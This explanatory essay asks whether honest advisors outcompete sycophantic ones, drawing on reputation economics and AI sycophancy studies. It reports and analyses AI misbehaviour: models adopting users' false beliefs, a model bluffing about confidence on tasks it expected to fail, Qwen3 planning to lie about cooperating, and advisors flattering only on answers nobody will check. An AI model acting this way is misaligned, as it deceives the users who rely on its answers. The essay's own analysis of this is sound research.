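# Do honest advisors outcompete sycophantic ones? Reputation, repeated dealings and the demand for flattery

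## Honest and sycophantic advisors, and what winning means

Sycophancy is the habit of telling people what they already believe or want to hear. Psychologists and organisational researchers have long studied it, mostly as flattery of the powerful. Since the early 2020s, AI researchers have also used the word for chatbots' tendency to agree too readily with their users.

Here, an advisor is any person or AI system that gives a user information or a judgement the user may act on. An honest advisor reports what it believes, whether or not the user will like it. A sycophantic advisor, or flatterer, shifts its report towards what the user already believes or wants to hear. According to a familiar argument, honest advisors should win in the long run, because users act on advice, find out how it turned out, and leave the advisors who misled them. Whether that is right depends partly on how often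 users find out, what they want from advice, and what "win" means.

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), which presents a questionnaire for measuring sycophancy, traces the term's use in AI to a few sources. In 2021, Cotra described sycophants as people who do whatever makes you happy in the short term, regardless of later consequences. In 2022, Perez and colleagues noticed that language models tend to repeat back a user's preferred answer. Sharma and colleagues then defined sycophancy as a tendency to give answers that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones, and this definition caught on.

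That definition fits false answers best, but much flattery contains none. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose a wider rule that requires three conditions. The user gives a cue, such as a stated belief, a leading question or a claim to expertise. The answer shifts towards that cue. The shift weakens the answer's accuracy, scrutiny of the user's premise, expression of uncertainty, correction of errors or coverage of alternatives. They tried the rule on only 48 items in a position paper, so it remains a proposal, but it sorts the difficult cases better than the older definition.

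### Two advisors in numbers

Take a user who faces a long series of questions with two possible answers each, such as whether to sign a lease or walk away. The user's first view is right 70% of the time. The flatterer always agrees, so it is right 70% of the time as well. The honest advisor is right 85% of the time, independently of the user: it does equally well on the questions that the user gets wrong and on those that the user gets right. Over 1,000 questions that gives:

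| | Honest advisor right | Honest advisor wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User right | 595 | 105 | 700 |
| User wrong | 255 | 45 | 300 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The honest advisor disagrees with the user in 105 + 255 = 360 cases, or 36% of the time (0.7 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.85). The honest advisor is right in 255 of these cases (71%) and the flatterer in the other 105. That gap of 150 cases accounts for the whole 15-percentage-point difference between their accuracy rates, 85% and 70%. A user of the honest advisor therefore hears unwelcome news on more than a third of questions, and that news is wrong 29% of the time.

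Suppose also that the flatterer knows as much as the honest advisor but doesn't say what it knows. Then in all 360 cases it agrees with a user it has reason to think is wrong. We can call this false agreement, even in the 105 cases where the user turns out to be right, because the flatterer had no way of knowing that.

### Warmth, honest error and the salesman

An advisor can tell a user kindly that her business plan will fail. Li and colleagues do not count politeness, warmth, empathy or sincere agreement as sycophancy, and a friendly tone alone does not meet their second condition. Tone is therefore poor evidence of whether any single answer is sycophantic. But *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that models trained for warmth also became more sycophantic, so a developer who trains for a warm tone may get flattery too.

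Honest error is harder to tell apart from flattery. In 45 of the 1,000 cases, the honest advisor agrees with a user who is wrong because it made the same mistake. Anyone who saw only those 45 answers would take it for a flatterer. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) deals with this by first asking the model each question neutrally, then examining only the questions it answers correctly.

An honest advisor should also treat the user's opinion as evidence, which can make honest updating hard to tell from sycophancy. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, took questions that four recent language models answered correctly and added a claim backing a wrong answer, varying who made the claim. The models followed it more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user. They also moved about as far towards the user's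 false belief when told that only a private grader, not the user, would see the answer, which is not what we would expect if they were seeking the user's approval. Shapira and colleagues conclude that much of this sycophancy is a matter of giving unsupported assertions too much weight, though the models still gave the user's word more weight than a neutral third party's.

An advisor like that may seem honest because it has come to "believe" the user and reports that belief, but it still counts as a flatterer. The definition above is based on the shift rather than the motive, and the result for the user is the same. Some apparent resistance to flattery is just stubbornness, which is the opposite failure. In the same experiments, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When a more credible source made the suggestion, Opus 5 still adopted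 it only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet 5, even though the suggestion was correct on half of the test questions.

In the running example, we can calculate how much weight the advisor should give the user's view. If both answers start out equally likely and the two parties disagree, the odds in favour of the advisor's answer are (0.85 / 0.15) × (0.30 / 0.70), or about 2.4 to 1, which is the 71% from before. The honest advisor should therefore become less confident when the user disagrees, but still report its own answer. For an advisor who is right only 60% of the time, the odds are about 0.64 to 1, so it should side with the user whenever they disagree, and would be perfectly honest in agreeing every time.

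A salesman's bias is different again. A broker on commission recommends the fund that pays the commission, whoever asks, while a flatterer recommends whichever fund the client walked in with. Motive does not separate them well, because human flatterers usually want something as well. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, describe human sycophancy as deliberate and self-serving, and trace the AI kind to training data, optimisation objectives and design choices. The better test is to change what the user believes or hopes, hold the facts fixed, and see whether the advice moves. The flatterer's does and the salesman's doesn't. (The change must leave the user's actual needs alone: recommending the coast to someone who likes the sea is just good advice.)

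The salesman also shows that an advisor who disagrees with the user isn't necessarily honest. If each answer is correct half the time, a salesman who always pushes the same answer is right only half the time, but contradicts the user on half of all questions, more often than the honest advisor does.

### Praise, one-sided evidence and silence

Suppose the user has written a novel and hopes to hear that it is good.

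Praising an author's good work is honest, provided the advisor would have said the same to an author who expected bad news. A flatterer would have used the same words, so the author can't tell from one instance of deserved praise which kind of advisor she has. Under Li and colleagues' rule, praise without grounds is sycophantic even when every factual statement around it is correct.

Now suppose the advisor truthfully describes three strong chapters but leaves out the weak ending. Du and colleagues note that flattery often works this way, by amplifying partial truths and playing down shortcomings. The omission is sycophantic if the advisor chose what to mention to suit the author's hopes. Economists treat this case separately from lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of the theory into models where an advisor can withhold information but not lie, and models where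 it can say anything.

Silence is the least certain case. Suppose the author asks about the dialogue, and the advisor notices that the plot collapses but says nothing. Li and colleagues include omitted corrections among the ways an answer can move towards the user. But no advisor mentions everything, so it seems reasonable to count silence as sycophantic only when the flaw bears on what the user is about to do and the advisor would have raised it with someone who didn't mind hearing it. Nobody observes that second condition directly with a human advisor, but with an AI system an experimenter can rerun the conversation with a different user.

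Both kinds of omission matter for the argument that honesty wins, because neither involves a false statement. A track record compares an advisor's past reports with what turned out to be true, so an advisor who flatters by leaving things out can keep a clean one.

### Why a single meeting gives no reason to resist flattery

Game theorists call a message cheap talk when the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the receiver cannot verify it on arrival. Most advice is like this. Crawford and Sobel (1982) gave the standard model in *Strategic Information Transmission*, in which a better-informed sender sends a message, a receiver acts on it, and the action determines how well both do. They showed that the sender will in effect reveal only a range in which the truth lies, and that messages can carry more information when the two parties' preferences are closer.

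Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, works through a small example that is easily applied to advice. A plan is worth 0, ¼, ½ or ¾, and the advisor wants the user to overvalue it by 3/16. If the user believed whatever value the advisor stated, the advisor would say a worthless plan was worth ¼, because that would put the user's valuation 1/16 from the advisor's target, while the truth would leave it 3/16 away. The user therefore cannot take exact values at face value. A cruder message ("top half" or "bottom half") can still be credible, depending on how likely each value was to begin with. At the extreme, an advisor who wants the user to say yes whatever the plan is worth conveys nothing by recommending it.

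An advisor that depends on approval is close to that extreme. Approval here means the user's rating of an answer on receiving it, before anyone knows the outcome. If the advisor meets the user only once, approval is its only reward, and the user rates agreement higher than disagreement, then the advisor does best to agree whatever it believes. This is somewhat worse than pure cheap talk, where the sender gains nothing from the words themselves.

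A user who knows that her advisor always agrees learns nothing from a yes, because the advisor would have said it even if she were wrong. Her view is still 70% likely to be right. A yes from an advisor she knew to be honest would raise that to 93% (595 of the 640 cases in which they agree). If she thought the advisor equally likely to be honest or sycophantic, a yes would raise it to about 79%.

Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, makes the same point about sellers. The seller already has the money by the time a product breaks down, so in a single sale it gains nothing from putting effort into quality. An advisor that cares about the truth for its own sake will be honest anyway. Any other advisor will be honest only under repeated play, a series of dealings in which its conduct now can change how users treat it later.

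### Four senses of "outcompete"

- An advisor can be chosen again by the users it has already advised.
- It can hold more users than its rivals, for whatever reason, including price, habit and advertising.
- Training can favour it. Developers adjust AI models towards answers that human raters, or programs that predict those raters' preferences, score highly. The winner here is a way of answering rather than a firm, and the rater does the choosing.
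- It can have more influence on decisions, meaning that its advice changes what users do.

An advisor can easily be better than a rival at keeping users and still have fewer of them. Suppose an honest advisor gains 10 new users a year and loses 5% of those it has, while a flatterer advertises heavily, gains 200 and loses half. The honest advisor levels off at 200 users and the flatterer at 400, even though the honest advisor's users are far more likely to choose it again.

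Success in training need not carry over to either of these. Earlier work reviewed by Shapira and colleagues found that both people and preference models rate affirming answers more highly. A rater who sees an answer once and never learns how it turned out rewards only approval. A model trained on such ratings might lose the users who check its answers.

The flatterer looks weakest when winning means having influence. Suppose 900 users each ask the flatterer one question, 100 users each ask the honest advisor one, and all of them follow the advice. The flatterer changes no one's choice between the two answers, while the honest advisor changes about 36, 25 or 26 of them for the better. The honest advisor therefore has all the influence with a tenth of the users. But if its users ignore it whenever it disagrees with them, it keeps them without influencing their choices, and they are right 70%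 of the time, like the flatterer's users.

However, an advisor's agreement can lead a hesitant user to act, even when it doesn't change which option they favour. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) found that people who talked to a sycophantic chatbot had stronger intentions to act on its advice.

### Discipline and selection

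Reputation here means what users believe about an advisor's type, whether or not they base that belief on a track record. Economists have used the word for two rather different processes, which Cabral describes as expecting an agent to do something and believing an agent to be something.

Discipline leads an advisor that would otherwise flatter to report honestly, because it fears losing users. Selection moves users from dishonest advisors to honest ones, even if no advisor changes its behavior, and whatever the advisors' motives. Fearon (2012), in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, makes this distinction for elections, between sanctioning poor performance and selecting good types. For AI systems, the developer is the one that fears losing users, and it can retrain or replace the model.

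Accuracy figures alone can't distinguish between a flatterer reforming and its users leaving. If half of all users follow each advisor, they are right 77.5% of the time on average. That average rises to 85% whether the flatterer becomes honest or all its users switch to the honest advisor.

A change at the online marketplace eBay shows how hard it is to separate selection from discipline in practice. In May 2008 eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative feedback on buyers, which many had used to retaliate against complaints, and service improved. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, followed about 15,000 sellers, found no increase in sellers quitting, and credited discipline, meaning that existing sellers behaved better. Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan (2018), in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study*, attributed 49–77%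 of the improvement to selection, because bad sellers left or sold less. They objected that the earlier study sampled seasoned sellers, who seldom quit, and that it also counts as selection when bad sellers sell less. When they applied their own method to the earlier study's data, selection still accounted for 48–58% of the improvement. They call their split a back-of-the-envelope calculation, but their second objection seems right, and both processes were probably at work.

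*Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025) shows that discipline and selection don't always reinforce each other. In its model, voters can keep or replace an incumbent. Some politicians always make an effort, and the rest are opportunists who would rather not. When effort is a small burden, performance reveals it well and politicians are patient, voters can get opportunists to make an effort from the first day. But the same conditions also allow other equilibria (stable patterns of mutual expectation) in which opportunists keep returning to office and shirking, because voters sometimes dismiss even an incumbent with a good reputation. When conditions are too poor for full discipline, selection is certain in the long run: voters eventually replace every opportunist who takes office, and at some point settle on a good type for ever.

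If this applies to advisors, honesty could win even if no flatterer reforms. But there must be honest advisors to choose from, and users must resemble the voters in the model, who all see the same record of performance and want only effort from an incumbent.

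## The argument that repeated dealings reward honesty

The argument for honesty under repeated play is that flattery usually costs an advisor more later than it gains now. It needs five premises:

1. The advisor persists under one identity. If it can drop a bad name and start again, losing a user's trust costs it little.
2. The advisor cares enough about the future. A consultant who retires next month, or a company desperate for sign-ups this quarter, will take the approval now.
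3. The user finds out about false agreement often enough. If nobody ever learns how the advice turned out, honest and sycophantic advisors have the same track record, namely none.
4. The user blames the advisor and can leave. She may put her failed restaurant down to the economy, or have nobody else to ask.
5. The user wants truth more than comfort. Otherwise she may discover the flattery and stay anyway, or leave an honest advisor for being unpleasant.

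Discipline fails if any of these is false. Selection is a little less demanding, because it can do without the second.

### When honesty pays

Some notation makes "enough" and "often enough" precise. Let f be the relationship's value to the advisor in each round, and b the bonus the advisor gets from one false agreement. The discount factor, δ, is between 0 and 1 and is the weight the advisor gives the next round's payoff relative to this round's. Observability, q, is the share of advice whose correctness the user later learns and traces to the advisor. Suppose for now that when the user learns the outcome, she can also tell whether the advisor believed its advice, and that she leaves for good if it didn't.

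An advisor that flatters once gains b immediately. With probability q the user finds out, and the advisor then loses f in the next round, f in the round after that, and so on. It gives these losses weights of δ, δ², δ³ and so on, which add up to δ/(1−δ). Honesty therefore pays when

b ≤ q × δ/(1−δ) × f

An advisor that plans to flatter at every opportunity faces the same condition, because its gains and its risk of discovery grow in step. If a false agreement brings a bonus of half a round's value (b = 0.5f), the condition gives these thresholds:

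| Discount factor δ | Weight on all future rounds, δ/(1−δ) | Lowest q at which honesty pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.005 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.06 |
| 0.7 | 2.3 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | none |

An advisor with δ = 0.9 stays honest even if the user catches only one in 18 false agreements, which is why the argument seems so strong to people who picture long relationships. But if δ is below one third, the advisor flatters even when the user catches every false agreement.

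### Honest advisors make mistakes too

When advice turns out to be wrong, the user seldom learns whether her advisor was flattering her or made an honest mistake.

Take the 360 questions in the running example on which the honest advisor disagrees with the user. False agreement would be wrong on 255 of them and the honest answer on 105. Suppose the user leaves over the first wrong answer she learns of. Flattery then raises the advisor's risk of losing her by only 150/360, or about 42%, of q. The relationship is also worth less to the advisor than before, because an advisor that is wrong 15% of the time will lose her eventually, however honest it is. The condition becomes

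b ≤ 0.42 × q × δ × f / (1 − δ + 0.15 × δ × q)

With b = 0.5f and δ = 0.9, q must now be at least 0.16 instead of 0.06. With δ = 0.5, no value of q is high enough. The rule is also bad for the user, because if she learned every outcome, she would dismiss an honest advisor after about seven questions on average and a flatterer after about three.

She does better to judge an advisor by a pattern of answers. Suppose she waits until she knows how 50 answers turned out, and leaves if 12 or more were wrong. She would then leave the honest advisor about 6% of the time and the flatterer about 86%. But if she learns the outcome of only one answer in ten, collecting those 50 takes about 500 questions, during which the flatterer keeps her business.

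Trust can also remove the penalty for bluffing. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an AI agent that tells a user how confident it is about a task. She then either pays it a fee to try or does the work herself at greater cost, and she sees how well the agent performs only if she pays. Some agents always report honestly, and the rest want fees. In the two-round game, honesty by every agent isn't stable. If the user took every confident report as sincere, she would blame each failure on bad luck, and bluffing wouldn't hurt the agent's reputation.

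Patience does not reliably stop an agent from bluffing either. An agent whose reputation can survive one failure bluffs on every hard task, however much it values the future. When one failure could ruin its reputation, a patient agent bluffs just often enough to leave the user undecided about whether to forgive a failure. Making the agent even more patient changes how often the user forgives it, but not how often it bluffs.

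Arghal and colleagues then had a language model play the agent and a program play the user, and told the model its true chance of success. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. Where theory predicts constant bluffing, it bluffed 72% of the time, apparently because it underestimated how much the user trusted it.

The theoretical result depends on users acting only on their current beliefs about the advisor. In a longer relationship, a user could make it a rule to leave after a bad run, even if she suspects bad luck, and that rule would deter bluffing. The rule is easiest to keep when another equally good advisor is available, because a user who would otherwise have to do the work herself will be tempted to forgive.

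### An honest advisor needs something to lose

The condition also depends on f, and nothing so far guarantees that f is large. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) model firms that promise high quality and whose managers place no value on honesty for its own sake. Their other assumptions help reputation deter cheating. Consumers know which firm they are buying from, a firm that cheats can't come back under a new name, and once it has cheated one customer, all the others know by the next period. Even so, every firm cheats if competition has pushed the price of high quality down to its production cost, because a firm that only breaks even on its customers loses nothing when they leave.

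High quality therefore requires a price far enough above cost that the future profits are worth more than the one-time gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler liken the amount above cost to "protection money" that consumers pay. They credit the basic idea to Adam Smith, who argued in 1776 that goldsmiths, physicians and attorneys earn more because people have to trust them.

Profits like these should attract new firms until the profits disappear. But customers distrust a low price, so firms compete instead by spending money they can't get back, such as on a logo, an expensive sign, or a carpet cut to fit one shop. A firm that loses its customers loses that investment too, so the spending works like a deposit. Heavy advertising can then be a good sign, since it suggests that the firm has a lot to lose.

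Being able to detect flattery is therefore not enough to keep an advisor honest. If an advisor earns nothing when a user comes back, f is zero, and the advisor will flatter her for any bonus, even if she discovers every false agreement.

Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, calculated that the extra profit, or premium over cost, must equal the interest rate per round multiplied by what the seller would save by cutting quality to the minimum. If buyers detect the true quality only some of the time, the interest rate must be divided by the probability of detection. Suppose that a good product costs 10 to make, a minimal one costs 6, and the interest rate is 10% a round. If buyers always notice the difference, the premium must be 0.40. If they notice one time in ten, the premium must be 4, which raises the price to 14. This is the discipline condition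 in different notation, where f is the premium, b is the saving and q is the probability of detection.

Delay similarly weakens the incentive to be honest, because the seller can keep cheating until the news arrives. Suppose an advisor has δ = 0.9 and b = 0.5f, and the user discovers every false agreement. If she leaves ten rounds after the first one, honesty is still slightly more profitable than flattery, but if she takes eleven, flattery is more profitable.

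Shapiro's model also suggests that changing its name is a costly way for an advisor to escape a bad reputation, unless users trust newcomers. New firms in the model must sell at the price of minimum-quality goods until they have proved themselves, and later profits repay them for those early losses. A seller that abandons a bad name has to bear those losses again.

The published version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983), still gives the premium both roles, deterring sellers from cutting quality and repaying them for building a reputation. But in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (1982), Shapiro found that when sellers choose their quality once and for all, reputation supports only a lower level than fully informed buyers would get, because the reward for good quality always comes late.

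### A known last round

The argument so far assumes that there is always another meeting. Suppose instead that an advisor and a user both know that their tenth meeting will be their last. In the tenth, the advisor has nothing to gain later from being honest, so it flatters, and the user expects it to. Nothing the advisor does in the ninth can change what happens in the tenth, so it flatters in the ninth as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier meeting, so the advisor flatters from the first.

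Klein and Leffler noticed this problem and pointed out that it arises only if both sides know of a date after which there will be no more dealings. If users know only that the relationship will end some day, the advisor still has something to lose in each round. The uncertainty weakens its incentive to be honest, because δ must be multiplied by the chance of another round. If δ = 0.9 and that chance is 90%, the advisor in the earlier example needs q to be at least 0.12. If the chance is 50%, it needs q to be at least 0.61.

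Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, found another solution, starting from a puzzle posed by the game theorist Reinhard Selten. A chain store faces a fixed number of potential rivals, one after another, and wants to scare them off by starting price wars. Fighting the last rival is pointless, so fighting the one before is pointless too, and by the same backward reasoning the store never fights anyone.

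Kreps and Wilson changed one assumption by having the store's rivals believe there is a small chance that it enjoys fighting. A store that doesn't enjoy fighting then has a reason to fight early rivals, to keep later ones unsure. If it gives in once, later rivals know it doesn't enjoy fighting and no longer fear it. In Kreps and Wilson's worked example, the rivals initially believe there is a 10% chance that the store enjoys fighting, and this keeps them out until only three are left, however many there were at the start. With the same payoffs, a 1% chance keeps them out until the last six, and a 0.1% chance until the last nine. Milgrom and Roberts explored many of the same issues in a companion article, *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, using models with more institutional detail.

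For advice, an honest character plays the role of the taste for fighting. If a relationship has a known end and users think that a few advisors are honest by nature, the others have a reason to imitate them until near the end. Reputation therefore can't entirely replace honesty for its own sake, because in such a relationship reputation depends on users believing that some advisors are honest by nature.

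In 1989 Fudenberg and Levine turned this kind of reasoning into a guarantee for a patient player. Suppose that users follow an advisor only when they think its next report is at least 80% likely to be honest, and that they initially see a 1% chance that it is honest by nature. If the advisor always reports honestly, then each time users put the chance of an honest report below 80%, the report they get multiplies their estimate that the advisor is honest by nature by at least 1.25. That estimate cannot exceed 100%, so users can distrust the advisor in at most 20 rounds.

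An advisor with δ = 0.999 loses at most 2% of the relationship's value in those 20 rounds, so it is guaranteed nearly all the benefits of being trusted. At δ = 0.9 it could lose 88%, so the guarantee is weak. The calculation also assumes that users learn after every round whether the report was honest, but most users of advice learn far less than that.

An honest advisor also doesn't do the same thing every time, unlike a store that always fights. *A reputation for honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2022) addresses this by studying a patient player who announces its intended action before each round and builds a reputation for honesty rather than for any particular action. Advice is harder to check than such announcements, because anyone who sees the player's action can tell whether it kept its word, but a user who sees advice fail can't tell whether the advisor believed it.

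None of this makes fee-seeking agents honest in the final round of the game that Arghal and colleagues analyse. They all claim high confidence whenever that claim determines whether they get paid.

### Saving up trust and spending it

An advisor may stop being honest before the relationship ends. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models an agent who must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain. The second agent becomes credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information, but at some point it may gain more by exploiting that credibility than by keeping it. An advisor whose interests oppose the user's tells the truth while little is at stake, because an advisor who shared her interests would do the same. It lies once the stakes are high enough to justify losing her trust permanently.

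The same logic applies to a flatterer, even though he isn't the user's enemy. The discipline condition above assumes the same bonus in every round, but in real life some questions matter far more than others. With q = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, the advisor stays honest as long as the bonus is below 0.9f. If flattery would bring 0.5f on each of 99 questions and 5f on the hundredth, the advisor will answer the first 99 honestly and flatter the user on the last.

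The bonus is probably largest when the user cares most about getting the answer she hopes for, such as praise for a novel that took her five years or approval for putting her savings into a restaurant. She also badly needs the truth on these questions. A long record of honesty on small questions is therefore weak evidence of what an advisor will say on a large one.

### The argument as made for AI

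Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) apply the argument to an AI system in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to think and behave. They write that Claude is "in an unusually repeated game" because it interacts with so many people, and that a lie that seems ethical in one conversation can severely damage trust in Claude afterwards. Anthropic therefore asks for a stricter standard of honesty than many people apply to themselves, under which Claude shouldn't even tell someone that it loves a gift it dislikes.

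The repetition here is mostly across users, many of whom may ask only a few questions. It rewards honesty only if users learn from each other's experience, as Klein and Leffler's consumers do. If each exposed false agreement loses the advisor only that user, having a million users doesn't strengthen its incentive to be honest, because each conversation carries a separate bonus and risk. If nine others hear about it and leave too, the expected loss is ten times as large, and an advisor with δ = 0.9 needs q to be only 0.006 instead of 0.06. Such news should matter more for an AI model than for a firm of human advisors. The same model answers everyone, so a lie to one user is good evidence of what it would tell another, though the developer is the one that loses the customers.

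In a blog essay, *Lies, Damned Lies and AI Sycophancy*, the economist Khan (2026) makes a similar case. "Much of the authority of a provider of information is vested in reputation," she writes, adding that people would stop trusting a professor who falsified data. She thinks AI models risk becoming redundant once users can't tell real approval from flattery, and she describes sycophancy as a response to short-term approval at the expense of the long-term returns to accuracy. She also reports that casual users get sycophantic AI while users in finance, medicine and science pay premium prices for systems that don't flatter. Klein and Leffler's theory would predict this, but she gives no figures for it.

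Language models can produce both this argument and its opposite. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), models play a game in which each decides whether to give something to another player and then reports what it did. Two of the models reasoned about an endless game with a discount factor of 0.99. DeepSeek-V3.1 cooperated and told the truth because it reasoned that it would lose much more later from a bad reputation than it could gain now. Qwen3-235B-Instruct concluded that without any history there was no credible threat of punishment, so it gave nothing and planned to claim that it had cooperated.

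Two transcripts are too few to show how often models reason in either way. But Qwen's reasoning has some merit. A high discount factor makes honesty worthwhile only if other players respond to dishonesty, and if everyone expects that nobody will, lying is stable too. Likewise, repeated dealings can keep an advisor honest, but only if users respond to dishonest advice.

### Answers that nobody will check

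Observability (q) is an average across questions, and some advisors can tell which answers the user will be able to check. Suppose q = 0.1 because the user always learns the outcome for 10% of her questions, such as whether she had time to catch her train, and never for the other 90%, such as whether a blunt email cost her a promotion. An advisor that can tell the two kinds apart will be honest about trains and flatter her about emails, and she will never catch it. If it can't tell them apart, it has to assume she might check any answer, and with δ = 0.9 and b = 0.5f it will be honest about both. Keeping an advisor uncertain about which answers someone will check can therefore do more good than checking a larger but predictable share.

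Reputation gives an advisor no reason to be honest when it can be sure that nobody will check, or in the last round of dealings. Honesty in those cases has to rest on other reasons. Anthropic gives several alongside the repeated-game argument: honesty is a core part of human ethics, people need to be able to trust what increasingly capable AI systems tell them, and practising honesty includes refusing to deceive yourself. If training instils these reasons in a model, they should hold in unobserved conversations as well as public ones.

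Users would like to choose advisors that are honest by nature, but they can judge them only by the answers they can check. On those answers, an advisor that is honest by nature behaves the same way as one that merely fears losing users. The more effectively that fear keeps advisors honest on checkable answers, the less users can learn from a track record about which advisors would be honest on everything else.

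## Whether users can find out who was right

Discipline and selection both depend on users being able to check the answers they get. This is the argument's most important premise, and observability (q) varies greatly between kinds of question.

### How soon and how clearly the answer comes

A programmer who asks whether her code will work can run it and find out within seconds. Little else could have affected the result in that time, so she can judge the advisor by it, and q is close to 1. But running the code tests only part of the advice, because a program that runs may have a security hole that she discovers years later, if at all.

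Feedback on advice about careers and money is slower and less clear. Suppose an honest advisor criticises a CV that a flatterer would have praised, and the job applicant rewrites it. If the new CV wins an interview from 20% of applications and the old one would have won 15%, the applicant would have to send about 330 applications before the results favoured the honest advice by 20 to 1. By then the job market would probably have changed.

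Some questions, such as who was at fault in a quarrel, never get a definite answer. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 people and found that a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made participants more convinced that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it. Such advice can also keep users from getting evidence about who was right, because someone who never apologises doesn't find out how her friend would have responded to an apology.

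Even when a question has an answer, the user may not find out who was right. If an honest advisor talks her out of opening a restaurant that would have failed, she never sees it fail, and the advisor gets no credit for preventing it. If a flatterer encourages her to open it, she may find out that the advice was bad.

Economists call a service a credence good if the buyer can't judge its quality even after using it. Darby and Karni introduced the idea in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), and Dulleck and Kerschbamer reviewed the theory in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006). The usual example is a garage that both diagnoses the fault and repairs it. It can do more work than the car needs, charge for work it didn't do, or do too little. The car runs after either of the first two frauds, so the driver can notice only the third. Much advice is harder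 to judge than a repair, because the person who takes it has no test as clear as whether the car runs.

### Learning with and without feedback

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) directly tested how much feedback matters in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* In four preregistered experiments, participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, one at a time, and answered each again afterwards. In the first three experiments, the advisor was OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for an assigned answer, true or false. In the first four conversations, the advisor was right every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always contradicted the participant, and the researchers measured how often the participant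 switched to its answer.

The first experiment kept 123 participants after exclusions, the second 128 and the third 420. The last question in the first two experiments was one the participant felt unsure about, but in the third it was the one they had answered most confidently and correctly, so the advisor always argued for a wrong answer. The third experiment also assigned feedback at random, which makes it the best test of the three.

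| Experiment | Participants learned the correct answers | Persuaded by an advisor that had always been right | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

People learned to rely on the better advisor when they got feedback, but without it, four wrong answers in a row didn't make them rely on an advisor less. The always-wrong advisor's 10-point lead in the last row could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that people prefer bad advice. About half the participants in the third experiment saw a one-line hint instead of having a conversation, and the pattern was similar. With feedback, 25% followed a hint from the always-right source and 6% followed one from the always-wrong source, compared with 19% and 16% without feedback.

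In these experiments, trust mostly started high and fell when people learned of errors, whereas the argument for honesty usually assumes that an advisor has to earn it. In the fourth experiment, the advisors were either GPT-5 or other participants, and in the first conversation the AI persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it. An advisor with a bad reputation could easily start again under a new name among users like these, because they didn't distrust newcomers as Shapiro's buyers do.

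That experiment had a final sample of 386 adults, and all the decision-makers among them learned the correct answers. Across all the conversations, they ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human advisor 65% of the time. A good record also helped the AI more. In the last conversation, an AI that had always been right persuaded 90% of people, and one that had been right half the time persuaded 55%. The figures for human advisors were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. But the human advisors were arguing for assigned answers that they often couldn't explain, and Jones and colleagues suspect that weak explanations offset the benefit of having been right. A doctor or accountant who knows the subject might gain as much from a good record as the AI did.

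Participants noticed differences in the advisors' reliability but often didn't act on them. In the second experiment, without feedback, they correctly judged that the always-right advisor made fewer errors than the others, yet followed it no more often. In the first, with feedback, they rated the always-wrong advisor 2.5 out of 7 for reliability but still switched to its answer 61% of the time. They also couldn't tell why it was wrong, and rated honest error and deliberate instruction almost equally as explanations. The basic discipline condition assumes that users can tell those two apart.

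Jones and colleagues also used a language model to label 3,563 conversations for 14 features, to see what successful advisors did. Flattery was the best predictor of success. When the AI flattered a participant who disagreed with it, the odds that the participant came to agree were 1.8 times as high, controlling for the other features, and 2.5 times as high if the flattery came in the AI's opening message. The study did not assign flattery at random, so the AI may have been more likely to flatter people who were already easier to persuade.

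These advisors had instructions to persuade, not to flatter, and in the last conversation they contradicted every participant, which a flatterer would not do. The experiments therefore test how well people detect bad advisors, and are only indirect evidence of how well they would detect sycophantic ones. Participants also earned nothing for correct answers and had only five short conversations in one sitting. A user with money at stake might well pay more attention, but she would still need some way to find out which answers were correct.

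### How many outcomes it takes

Even perfect feedback takes time to separate a good advisor from a mediocre one. Suppose the user in the running example thinks at first that her advisor is equally likely to be right 85% of the time or 70% of the time. Each correct answer multiplies the odds in favour of 85% by 0.85/0.70, or about 1.21. Each wrong answer halves them, because the worse advisor is wrong twice as often. If the advisor is in fact the honest one, each outcome adds on average

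0.85 × ln(0.85/0.70) + 0.15 × ln(0.15/0.30) ≈ 0.061

to the natural logarithm of the odds. Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to a logarithm of about 3.0, so she needs about 49 known outcomes. If she learns the outcome of one answer in ten, that means about 490 pieces of advice, and at one question a week it would take her more than nine years.

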